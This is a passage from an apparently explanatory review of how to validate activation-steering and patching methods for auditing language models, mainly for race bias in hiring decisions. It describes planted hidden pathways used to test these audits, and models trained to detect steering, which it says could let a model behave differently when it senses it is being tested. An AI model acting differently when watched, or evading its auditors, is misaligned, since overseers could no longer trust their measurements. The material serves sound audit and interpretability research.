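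BERT is an old model that fills in missing words instead of writing text. Khorasani and colleagues measured the same quantities on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. On subject-verb agreement with a distracting noun, AlterRep's reliability was 0.91 in Llama but 0.51 in Pythia. Their own method's reliability was about 0.97 in both. This method needs no probe because it moves the activation in the direction that most raises the score of the desired next word ("are") relative to the original one ("is").

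That makes it a poor choice for an audit. In a hiring test, it would push the activation directly from "yes" toward "no", changing the answer whether or not the model used race. Both sets of experiments also concern grammar, where the attribute has few values and the right answer is known. They don't show how complete or selective an edit would be for race or for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

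### Side effects in generated text

Probes detect only the side effects they were trained to detect. Comparing the model's output before and after an edit can reveal others, as long as random sampling doesn't add its own differences. If the auditor controls the sampling noise from the start, coupled sampling prevents this by using the same noise for both outputs. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) extends the method to existing text by working out what noise could have produced it.

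At each position, the token that appears in the text must have had the highest total of logit plus Gumbel noise. The method draws a total for that token, then draws a lower total for every other token. Subtracting the logits from these totals gives the noise. The edited model then generates text with the same noise, which shows how the original might have read if the edited model had produced it. The result depends on the choice of Gumbel noise, since other sampling mechanisms could give the same token probabilities but different counterfactual texts.

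Ravfogel and colleagues gave GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and let them write up to 25 more tokens. The researchers then regenerated the continuations after several interventions. One steered activations so that the representations of male biographies took on the statistics of female ones. The steering also changed unrelated continuations, though ideally it would leave a sentence about a moth or a record album untouched. Even the most precise intervention, which edited the model's weights so that it placed the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, produced an edit distance of 10 to 15% on these unrelated sentences.

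They also applied the Louvre edit to 75 sentences that did mention the museum and Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions put the Louvre in Rome, and the rest still had it in Paris. The edit also changed details other than the location. One sentence that had dated the museum's founding to 1308, for example, now dated it to 1108 and credited a pope.

Edit distance can exaggerate the damage, because one different token changes the context for every later token. Some differences may also be legitimate, since a change of gender can change a Wikipedia sentence about a person. An auditor should therefore also compare the probabilities of the first generated token and repeat the test with a random edit of the same size.

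### Random directions

Any large enough change to a model's activations may change its answers, so the usual control is a random direction of the same length as the intended one. A single random direction is not enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories by OLMo toward or away from one category of event. At the two highest strengths, the random direction lowered the frequency of that category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended direction had much larger effects, but testing one random direction can't show how large an effect chance could produce. The number of random directions also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048.

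Vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts, because it is more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore scales each random direction until it changes next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the direction being tested does. In Qwen3-14B, a direction meant to reduce sycophancy had an effect of 4.23 on the paper's scale. Of the 320 random directions, 95% scored below 2.35 and none reached 4.23.

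They also built 320 directions by randomly reversing the labels within each training pair. This seems a stricter control because it keeps the same examples and calculation. Four of these directions beat the real one, but all four pointed nearly the same way as the original, with cosines above 0.80 (a cosine of 1 means identical directions, and 0 means perpendicular ones). A quarter of all the shuffled directions had cosines above 0.5. If most pairs differ along one shared line, randomly reversing their labels often leaves a vector on that line, and rescaling restores its length. An auditor who uses shuffled labels should therefore report the cosines, since a control with a strong effect may be a copy of the direction under test.

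Raj applied all three controls to 109 interventions. The real directions raised the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average, while the controls' effects stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the effects came from those particular directions, but the confounded direction g + 0.5c would pass the same test, because it would also have a larger effect than every random vector. To separate race from class, the auditor also needs a class direction, built from examples balanced by race, and should check whether an equally large edit along it has the same effect.

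### Several strengths

Measuring an effect at only one steering strength can mislead auditors about both its size and its sign. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as steering gets stronger. They found the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models. Steering could therefore raise the probability of "yes" at one strength and lower it at another.

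The auditor should report the whole curve, including negative strengths. The distance between the group means is a natural unit for strength because it is the size of the difference the attribute makes on real inputs. To compare layers or models, Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer.

Reversing a steering direction should reverse its effect. Raj found that it did for sycophancy in free-form answers, which scored 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering on a scale from 0 to 4. For hallucination, both negative and positive steering raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Those directions had both raised and lowered the behavior on multiple-choice questions, so a yes-or-no audit doesn't show how the same edit will affect longer answers.

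### Held-out probes and unrelated tasks

The probes that measure completeness and selectivity should be trained on different examples from those used to find the direction. Canby and colleagues also chose these examples so that the targeted attribute and the other one were statistically independent. A résumé audit would therefore balance race and class in the examples used to train both probes. Otherwise, the race probe may partly detect class, and a change in class will look like a change in race. A nonlinear probe is also useful, because a linear edit can stop a linear probe from detecting an attribute that other methods can still detect.

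Finally, the auditor should test the edited model on tasks unrelated to the attribute. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their edit lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by only 0.1 points but Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. One benchmark can miss damage to other abilities. Raj chose intervention strengths meant to keep losses on three benchmarks, including MMLU, within three points, but the same interventions lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 10.2 points on average. That average is imprecise because it comes from only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 interventions showed a clear decline individually.

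A more targeted test applies the edit to inputs that it should not affect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) edited Llama 3.1 8B to replace one concept with another, then made the same edit on questions about a third concept that the model had answered correctly. The most effective method scored 0.56 on producing the intended change and made 21% of the unrelated answers wrong. The least effective scored 0.16 and made 6% wrong. In a résumé audit, the auditor could ask the edited model whether the applicant has a degree or how many years of experience the résumé lists. If the model now gets these wrong, a changed hiring decision may have nothing to do with race.

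## Checking that the altered activations are states the model could reach

An edit can pass all of these tests and still put the model in a state that no résumé would produce. At any layer and token position, the activations from ordinary inputs usually occupy only part of the space of possible vectors. Researchers call that part the activation manifold. The auditor has to decide which inputs count as ordinary, such as real résumés in a hiring audit. If an edited activation lies off the manifold, a changed answer may reflect the model's response to unusual activations rather than to race. Tests of completeness and selectivity can't rule this out, because a probe can read the intended race from an activation that no text would produce.

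### Mixing two ordinary activations

Patching can leave the manifold even when both activations come from real inputs. Grant and colleagues prove this for a manifold shaped like a disc, with center c and radius r. Take two natural activations, c + u and c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. The patch keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other:

patched activation = c + (u₁, v₂)

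distance from the center = √(u₁² + v₂²)

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both activations lie on the edge of the disc. The patched activation, (r, r), is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the origin, about 41% farther out. Each of its coordinates is normal by itself, but the combination is impossible. In a résumé audit, the first coordinate might be the position along a race direction and the second might reflect the applicant's college.

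That is the worst case, and if both points are drawn at random from the disc, the patched point lands outside only about 9.5% of the time. But Grant and colleagues also prove that the only convex shape that always contains the patched point is a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates. For race, such a box would require every position along the race direction to occur with every value of everything else, which is implausible when names, colleges and neighborhoods are correlated.

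Grant and colleagues then compared edited and natural activations in Llama-based models for mean-difference patching (adding the difference between two group means), sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. With the autoencoders, they only reconstructed the activations and changed no features. They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They add that this doesn't make the methods invalid, since some departures from the manifold of natural activations have no effect.

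### When leaving the manifold matters

The simplest harmless case involves a later layer that multiplies the activation h by a matrix of weights W. Suppose the edit adds an unnatural component n for which Wn = 0. Then

W(h + n) = Wh + Wn = Wh,

so the layer computes exactly what it would have computed without n. Departures can also be harmless when later layers ignore small differences. Imagine a model that encodes years of experience along one direction and seniority along another, and whose later layers check only whether seniority is positive. A patch could combine 20 years of experience with the seniority value of someone who has 10. That combination may never occur naturally, but both seniority values are positive, so the answer stays the same.

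Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it changes the answer through a computation that natural inputs never trigger. They illustrate this with a small network that takes an activation with four entries and has three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table show what happens when the researcher adds this difference to the B activations.

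| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer from B to A, so a researcher who looks only at the answers will count two successes. In the first B activation, the edit works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input and is therefore part of a hidden pathway. In the second, the edit works through unit 1, which natural A inputs also use.

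A hidden pathway can also cause problems later. Grant and colleagues add a context-dependent value and a third possible answer, C, to the network. When the context value is 0.9, the first edited activation produces C, although no natural activation would do so at that value. An auditor could therefore test an edit on one set of prompts, find that it works as intended, and then get unrelated changes on another set.

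### A patch along a direction the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a hidden pathway of this kind. Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is

2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Suppose the activation for input x is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero for every input, so the output depends on x only through the third. Patching along the direction that combines the first two entries equally, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

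Changing the input to 5 would have produced the same result. The patch took the difference between the runs in the first entry and wrote part of it into the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In a hiring model, the first entry might hold a trace of race that no later layer uses. A patch could turn that trace into a change in the decision, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model discriminates at that point.

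Many changes to a feed-forward block's activation have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 small, each block expands its input to 3,072 entries and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded activation cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, that stop just before naming the person John gave something to, in this case Mary. They ran an alignment search inside a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Patching the resulting direction reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the block's whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

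Patching a direction in the residual stream gave very different results. It reduced the gap by 140.7%, so the model now favored the wrong name on average. After a similar removal, the reduction was 127.5%, and patching the whole activation reduced the gap by 123.6%. Information can bypass a feed-forward block, but everything that later layers receive from earlier computation at that token position passes through the residual stream. An auditor can therefore lower the risk of this illusion by editing the residual stream.

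Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common, but they see it as part of how networks spread information over many entries rather than as an illusion. They also show that a sound direction can fail when its unused part is removed. In the copying network, the third entry carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an unused part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a used part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the used part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

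This depends on how the auditor scales the used part. If the auditor rescales it to length one, the patch gives 5 again and the sound direction passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. Without rescaling, the sound direction keeps 20% of its effect and the illusory one keeps 40%. So the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, although it gave clearly different results at the two places in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues note that a change of coordinates makes the illusory direction in the copying network the faithful one. They argue that such a change in a real model would have to mix activations from separate components.

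The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit gap would shrink by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a task, so three shifts of this size together would change the answer. An auditor also has reason to care about shifts that change no decision, so the low rate of changed answers isn't enough to dismiss the result. Neither team could count how often real interventions succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because nobody knew the true mechanism in each case.

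### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026) got around this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building the hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chooses between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". In the other, it chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

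Each altered model has 24 planted units. A unit responds to one direction in a later layer, and its threshold is slightly above the highest value that any of the test prompts produces. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model gives the same answers as before. It fires only if an intervention pushes the later layer beyond its usual range. When that happens, the unit can affect the answer in one of four ways:

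- through new units that are otherwise silent
- through one existing neuron
- through 64 existing neurons
- through 128 existing neurons, each of which stays within its natural range, so that only their combination is unusual

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. They could switch the planted units off and repeat any intervention. If an intervention produced the expected answer only with the units on, they labeled it a wrong-mechanism success.

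Next they tested whether distance from the manifold identifies these cases. One measure was the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. Another, local PCA, fits a flat surface to a group of neighboring natural activations and measures the edited activation's distance from that surface. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine success. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

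On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. On subject-verb agreement, they never exceeded 0.62. Edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism on the gender task were therefore usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. That may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways, so distance might not be worse than guessing in an ordinary model. Even so, a short distance doesn't show that an edit worked through the natural mechanism.

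The distance measures performed better when Liu and Chen included interventions that failed to produce the expected answer. The nearest-neighbor measure then scored 0.53 to 0.84 at finding cases where a planted pathway accounted for most of the decision. An auditor who validated a distance measure on all interventions would therefore trust it too much on the successful ones, the only ones that count as evidence.

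*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software tool that flags patches by their Mahalanobis distance from natural activations, which accounts for how much those activations vary in each direction. The tool labels a distant patch pernicious if its effect is large and harmless if its effect is small. But a patch that reveals real discrimination should also have a large effect. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of this distance among successful interventions ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway.

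### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the edit. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group them by answer. For each answer, record the range of every feed-forward neuron in the layers after the edit, at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the edited model and note its answer and the logit gap in favor of that answer.
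3. Repeat the edited run, but force every one of those neurons into the range recorded for prompts that naturally lead to the same answer. Work through the layers in order, so that each one receives the corrected output of the layers before it.
4. Subtract the new logit gap from the old one and divide by the median gap on natural prompts. If the result is negative, count it as zero.

Suppose the model answers "no" in an edited résumé run with a logit gap of 3.0, and clamping reduces the gap to 0.5. If the median natural gap is 2.0, the score is (3.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 1.25. Unusual activity in the later layers added 2.5 to the gap, which is more than the entire median natural gap, so the auditor shouldn't treat this "no" as evidence of the model's normal mechanism.

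Grant and colleagues' small network shows why clamping can work better than measuring distance. Unit 3 is zero for both natural A activations, so clamping sets it to zero and the first edited activation no longer gives the answer A. The second edited activation uses unit 1, whose value of 0.25 is within the natural range, so clamping changes nothing.

When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model. The test's design partly guarantees these results, because clamping a planted unit that is always silent on natural prompts is almost the same as switching it off, and Liu and Chen used switching it off to define a wrong-mechanism success. They describe these cases as a sanity check.

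The pathways that keep every neuron within its range are the harder test. For these, Liu and Chen also tried a version that projects each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to 30 natural neighbors before clamping it. The table gives each version's AUROC on these pathways.

| Model | Gender, clamping only | Gender, projection first | Agreement, clamping only | Agreement, projection first |
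|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps in most cases, but on the gender task it is little better than guessing in GPT-2 and no better in Qwen. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention or other positions. It also needs a small set of possible answers, so it suits a yes-or-no hiring question but not a long piece of advice.

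### Searches that find the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen's results suggest that distributed alignment search, which Nguyen and Tan used to find their race subspace, needs particular care. On the gender task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, 81 to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways rather than on the model's own mechanism.

Another search could not use the direction that the model normally relies on or the 32 main directions along which its activations vary. It still produced the expected answer in about 8 to 26% of gender examples, mostly through planted pathways. An auditor who finds a working subspace in an unlikely place should therefore suspect that the search created it before concluding that the model stores gender twice.

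Training can push the search back toward natural activations. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for distance from the average natural activation with the intended values. At small strengths, this brought patched activations closer to natural ones in a Llama-based model without reducing accuracy, though they warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains. Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activity in the later layers. In GPT-2, this reduced the share of gender successes that depended on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not rescue the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining gender successes still went through planted pathways. (Patching in a complete activation from a natural run is another remedy.)

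The planted pathways show only what can happen, so Liu and Chen checked how often it does by applying the clamping test to the four models without any planted units. They counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1. With full patches, mean-difference patching and ordinary alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any model and task. The restricted search was also clean in Pythia-6.9B. When it excluded only one main direction of variation beyond the usual one, none of its 2,232 successes was suspect. These results favor Wu and colleagues' view that a direction found in an unexpected place may carry part of the model's real signal.

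Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On subject-verb agreement, about 30% of its restricted-search successes were suspect, whether the search excluded one main direction (49 of 154) or four (47 of 155). On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%, from about 70 successes each. All the suspect cases came from edits at the final token, where full patches and mean-difference patching produced none. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because clamping can make later layers compensate, which can exaggerate how much the decision depended on unusual activity.

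The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80 to 94% of the successes that came through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed inside. Both tasks are also short and grammatical, so these rates may not hold for a hiring decision.

### A cosine of 0.9984

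A recent audit shows how easily a weak check can seem convincing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, studied gender bias in models that answer questions about photographs. Each question has the form "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", and they asked it once with the person's true gender and once with the opposite one. They then reran the opposite-gender question with a mixture at one layer:

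edited activation = 0.4 × (true-gender activation) + 0.6 × (opposite-gender activation).

They report a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984 and conclude that the edited activation stays on the manifold. The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the point (100, 0). The point (100, 5) is five times too far out, but its cosine with the center is

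100 / √(100² + 5²) = 0.9988,

which would pass. Cosine compares directions from the origin, and, as Marshall and colleagues point out, typical activations are often far from the origin. Most of the similarity may therefore come from what all activations have in common.

The paper's main text also doesn't specify which two vectors the cosine compares. If they are the edited and opposite-gender activations, a high value is almost inevitable because the edit mixes in the opposite-gender activation. For two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.99, the mixture has a cosine of 0.9984 with the opposite-gender one, whatever the shape of the manifold. A better check would compare the edit with the natural variation around it, but Liu and Chen's results show that even this check can't identify the mechanism.

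Zhao and colleagues also cite a KL divergence below 0.15. KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions, so a small value can't show how the model arrived at its answer. In Makelov and colleagues' copying network, for example, the illusory patch produces exactly the right output.

Some of the audit's main results don't depend on the manifold claim. Zhao and colleagues say that they measured sensitivity to forced replacement, not mechanisms that operate naturally, and their separate estimates of the natural mediated effect were close to zero. Their maps of the layers can be used to measure that sensitivity. To support a stronger claim, they could apply the clamping test to the language layers, since the model only has to answer yes or no.

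### Whether the model notices the edit

An activation edit can also mislead an auditor if the model detects it, because the answer might then change in response to the edit itself rather than the attribute. This matters most in tests of evaluation awareness, where the model could take signs of an edit as evidence that it is being tested.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected steering in 95.5% of trials and named the right concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected it in 43.3%. No model reported steering when no vector had been added. Before this training, the models detected steering in 0 to 8.1% of trials.

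So an auditor of an ordinary open model probably doesn't have to worry much about explicit detection yet. But these figures only count what the models reported. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite other work that found signs of detection inside models that hadn't been trained to detect steering, though the final layers suppressed those signs. A developer could also give a model this ability by accident, for instance by training it on tasks that involve steering.

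Detection depended strongly on the size of the edit. In the trained Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 0% at half the natural difference between a concept prompt and neutral prompts, 56% at the full difference, and 94% at twice the difference. Keeping the edit close to the natural group difference therefore reduces the risk of detection, but may not remove it.

The usual random-direction control would not reveal whether a model changed its behavior because it noticed the steering. The trained Gemma model detected vectors computed by methods similar to the one used in its training in 64 to 96% of trials, but detected random vectors of the same length in 0%. If such a model changed its behavior when it noticed steering, it would react to the real direction and ignore the random ones, which is the same pattern an auditor would see if the attribute had caused the change. An auditor can ask the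 steered and unsteered models whether anything has altered their activations, though a "no" is weak evidence.

Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the trained models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than with the original models. The training may have weakened the models in other ways. Without any steering, the trained Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested only added vectors, so it is unknown how often a model would notice a patch from another natural run.

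### Unnatural prompts

Rewriting the prompt doesn't guarantee a natural state either. The model can reach any activations it computes from text, but they may lie outside the range for ordinary inputs. In the photograph audit, the reversed question asks about a gender that the photo does not show. If an auditor changes "she" to "he" in a biography but leaves in a degree from a women's college, the biography becomes one that hardly anyone would write.

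An odd rewritten résumé could trigger a hidden pathway just as a patch could. The auditor can check for this in the same way, by recording the neurons' activation ranges on real résumés and clamping the later layers to those ranges while the model reads the rewritten one. The result would still mean something different because, unlike a patched activation, an odd résumé could come from a real applicant, who would receive whatever answer the model gives.

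## Audits of protected attributes and user identity

Karvonen and Marks used both prompt rewriting and activation intervention on the same hiring decisions, so their work shows what each method adds. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, added names and pronouns that signaled race and gender, and asked eight models whether to interview the candidate. Four were open models whose activations they could edit. The others (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude) were commercial systems they could test only through prompts. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph statement on equal opportunity.

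### Gaps that appear with a realistic employer

With bare résumés, the race gap averaged over the four instructions was at most 2 percentage points in every model. Karvonen and Marks then added job locations and a description of Meta's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gaps grew to 2.1 to 11.6 points in the open models and 6.6 to 8.9 points in three commercial ones, all in favor of Black applicants.

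When Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, the gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same size, which suggests that those passages don't explain the direction of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps in the same direction with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

Asking commercial models to give brief reasons before answering reduced the average gaps to between 0.1 and 3.9 points, but the gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.8 points when the prompt also required candidates from the top 10%. The reasons never mentioned race or gender, so an auditor who read only the reasons would have found nothing wrong. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Tamika Williams and described her government experience as transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

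These gaps are total effects of changing the name and pronouns, in one hiring context at a time. The missing check is a swap between two names of the same race and gender. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two names in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%, but its net gap was only 3 points. So about 2,180 of those changes must have favored the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some of the changes may reflect particular names rather than race, and same-race swaps would show how many to expect. Incidental wording is less likely to explain the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because those gaps were in the same direction in every model.

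### What neutralizing the race direction shows

Karvonen and Marks then moved each model's activations for every applicant to the midpoint between the groups along the race and gender directions. The table gives the percentage of applicants each open model chose to interview in the Meta context, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
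|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 |

Every average gap fell below 1 point. The averages slightly understate the remaining gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Across the separate instructions, Mistral's remaining gap ranged from 1.8 points in favor of Black applicants to 3.2 points in favor of White applicants, still far smaller than the 14.9 points it reached before the edit.

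The interview rates are harder to explain. If the edit only gave everyone a racially neutral value, the new rate should fall between the two old ones, as it did in Gemma-2. In Gemma-3 12B, the rates for both groups rose well above either old rate. In Mistral, the gap closed because the rate for Black applicants fell by almost 13 points, to slightly below the old White rate. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the result in Gemma-3 12B, where the rate rose by 18.6 points for White applicants and 8.5 points for Black applicants. Either the midpoint itself affects the rates or the edit changed something besides race and gender.

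The gap that remains after the edit is a controlled direct effect. Its small size shows that the original gap depended on differences along the edited directions. To measure the mediated effect as well, Karvonen and Marks would have had to patch the Black applicants' values into runs on résumés with White names. They did not need to, because they built the edit to reduce bias.

The edit also neutralized race and gender together, at every token and layer, so the result doesn't show how much the race direction contributed by itself or where in the model it matters. An equally large edit along random directions would test whether any disturbance of this size closes the gap, and an edit along a social-class direction would test whether the names' class associations are responsible.

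The college experiment partly addresses the concern about names. When the only cue was an alumni network, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favored applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favored the other applicants by 1.0 and 2.2 points, respectively. The edit therefore removed something that names and colleges share, most plausibly race.

None of this evidence about mechanisms extends to the commercial models. Their gaps in the same context were similar in size, but different internal mechanisms can produce similar gaps.

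### A race subspace that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan had much less success when they moved a race representation from one kind of prompt to another. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. In their admissions task, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. Telling it not to discriminate raised its bias score from 13.5 to 19.6 and lowered its acceptance rate by 25 percentage points. The same instruction brought Llama's bias score close to zero, but only because Llama then accepted almost everyone.

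Nguyen and Tan also tried Gemma's race subspace from that task in three new settings. The table shows the bias score after each edit, with the percentage-point change in acceptance rate in parentheses.

| New setting | No edit | Race subspace set to its average | Random subspace removed | Whole activation set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4) | 4.0 (+6) | 20.7 (−38) |
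| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37) | 6.5 (+23) | 15.2 (−8) |
| Race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21) | 23.0 (−5) | 5.1 (+16) |

Removing the random subspace achieved 72% of the reduction seen in the transfer to hiring, so the transfer was less successful than it looks. When race was stated, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging the race subspace, so little of the effect can be attributed to the subspace. With the bulleted list, the score fell because the model rejected nearly everyone. At an acceptance rate of about 4%, the score could not exceed 6.5 even if the model never accepted the same profile under two races.

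An auditor could draw two opposite mistaken conclusions from the bulleted list. One is that the edit made the model fair, since the bias score fell by two-thirds. The other is that race has no mediated effect in this format, since Nguyen and Tan report that patching the old subspace on bulleted profiles reproduced the effect of a name change no better than patching a random one did. But the unedited model still accepted 44% of White applicants and 37% of Black ones, so names clearly mattered in a way the old subspace failed to capture.

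To guard against this, the auditor should also patch the whole activation from the name-swapped prompt at the same layer and token. If this reproduces the gap but patching the subspace does not, the subspace has missed the relevant information, and the auditor should fit a new one in the new format. A null result counts as evidence only if the auditor has shown that the same procedure can detect an effect in that format.

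Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the decision setting, but their prompts differ in more than format. The original admissions prompt says to "be very selective" and gives the university's acceptance rate as 1%, while the bulleted one says to "consider carefully" and gives a rate of 20%. Stating the race also reversed the bias, with Gemma accepting 19% of applicants described as White and 57% of those described as Black. Tonneau and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between cues. The name subspace may therefore have failed because Gemma treats a stated race differently, not because it stores race somewhere else.

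Nguyen and Tan's results may also differ from Karvonen and Marks's partly because Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce decisions on one kind of prompt, while Karvonen and Marks found their direction without using any decisions. Nguyen and Tan estimated a mediated effect in the original setting and included random controls, but they did not test whether their patches worked through the later layers' normal activity.

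A model may also discriminate through different components in different tasks. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B. This reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions but left the model able to recognize the demographics that names suggest. Switching off the same features in education tasks increased overall bias. If discrimination depends on such task-specific features, an auditor could find an accurate general representation of race and still miss the features that affect a given decision.

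### Ignoring race and not knowing it

Employers can also tell a model to disregard race, or delete race from the input. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares the two approaches. It uses 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario was written for every combination of two genders and four races, giving 520 prompts. A blinded version of each scenario omitted race and gender and used "they" as the pronoun.

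For each prompt, they subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes". The table shows how far this difference was, on average, from its value in the blinded version.

| Prompt with race and gender included | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
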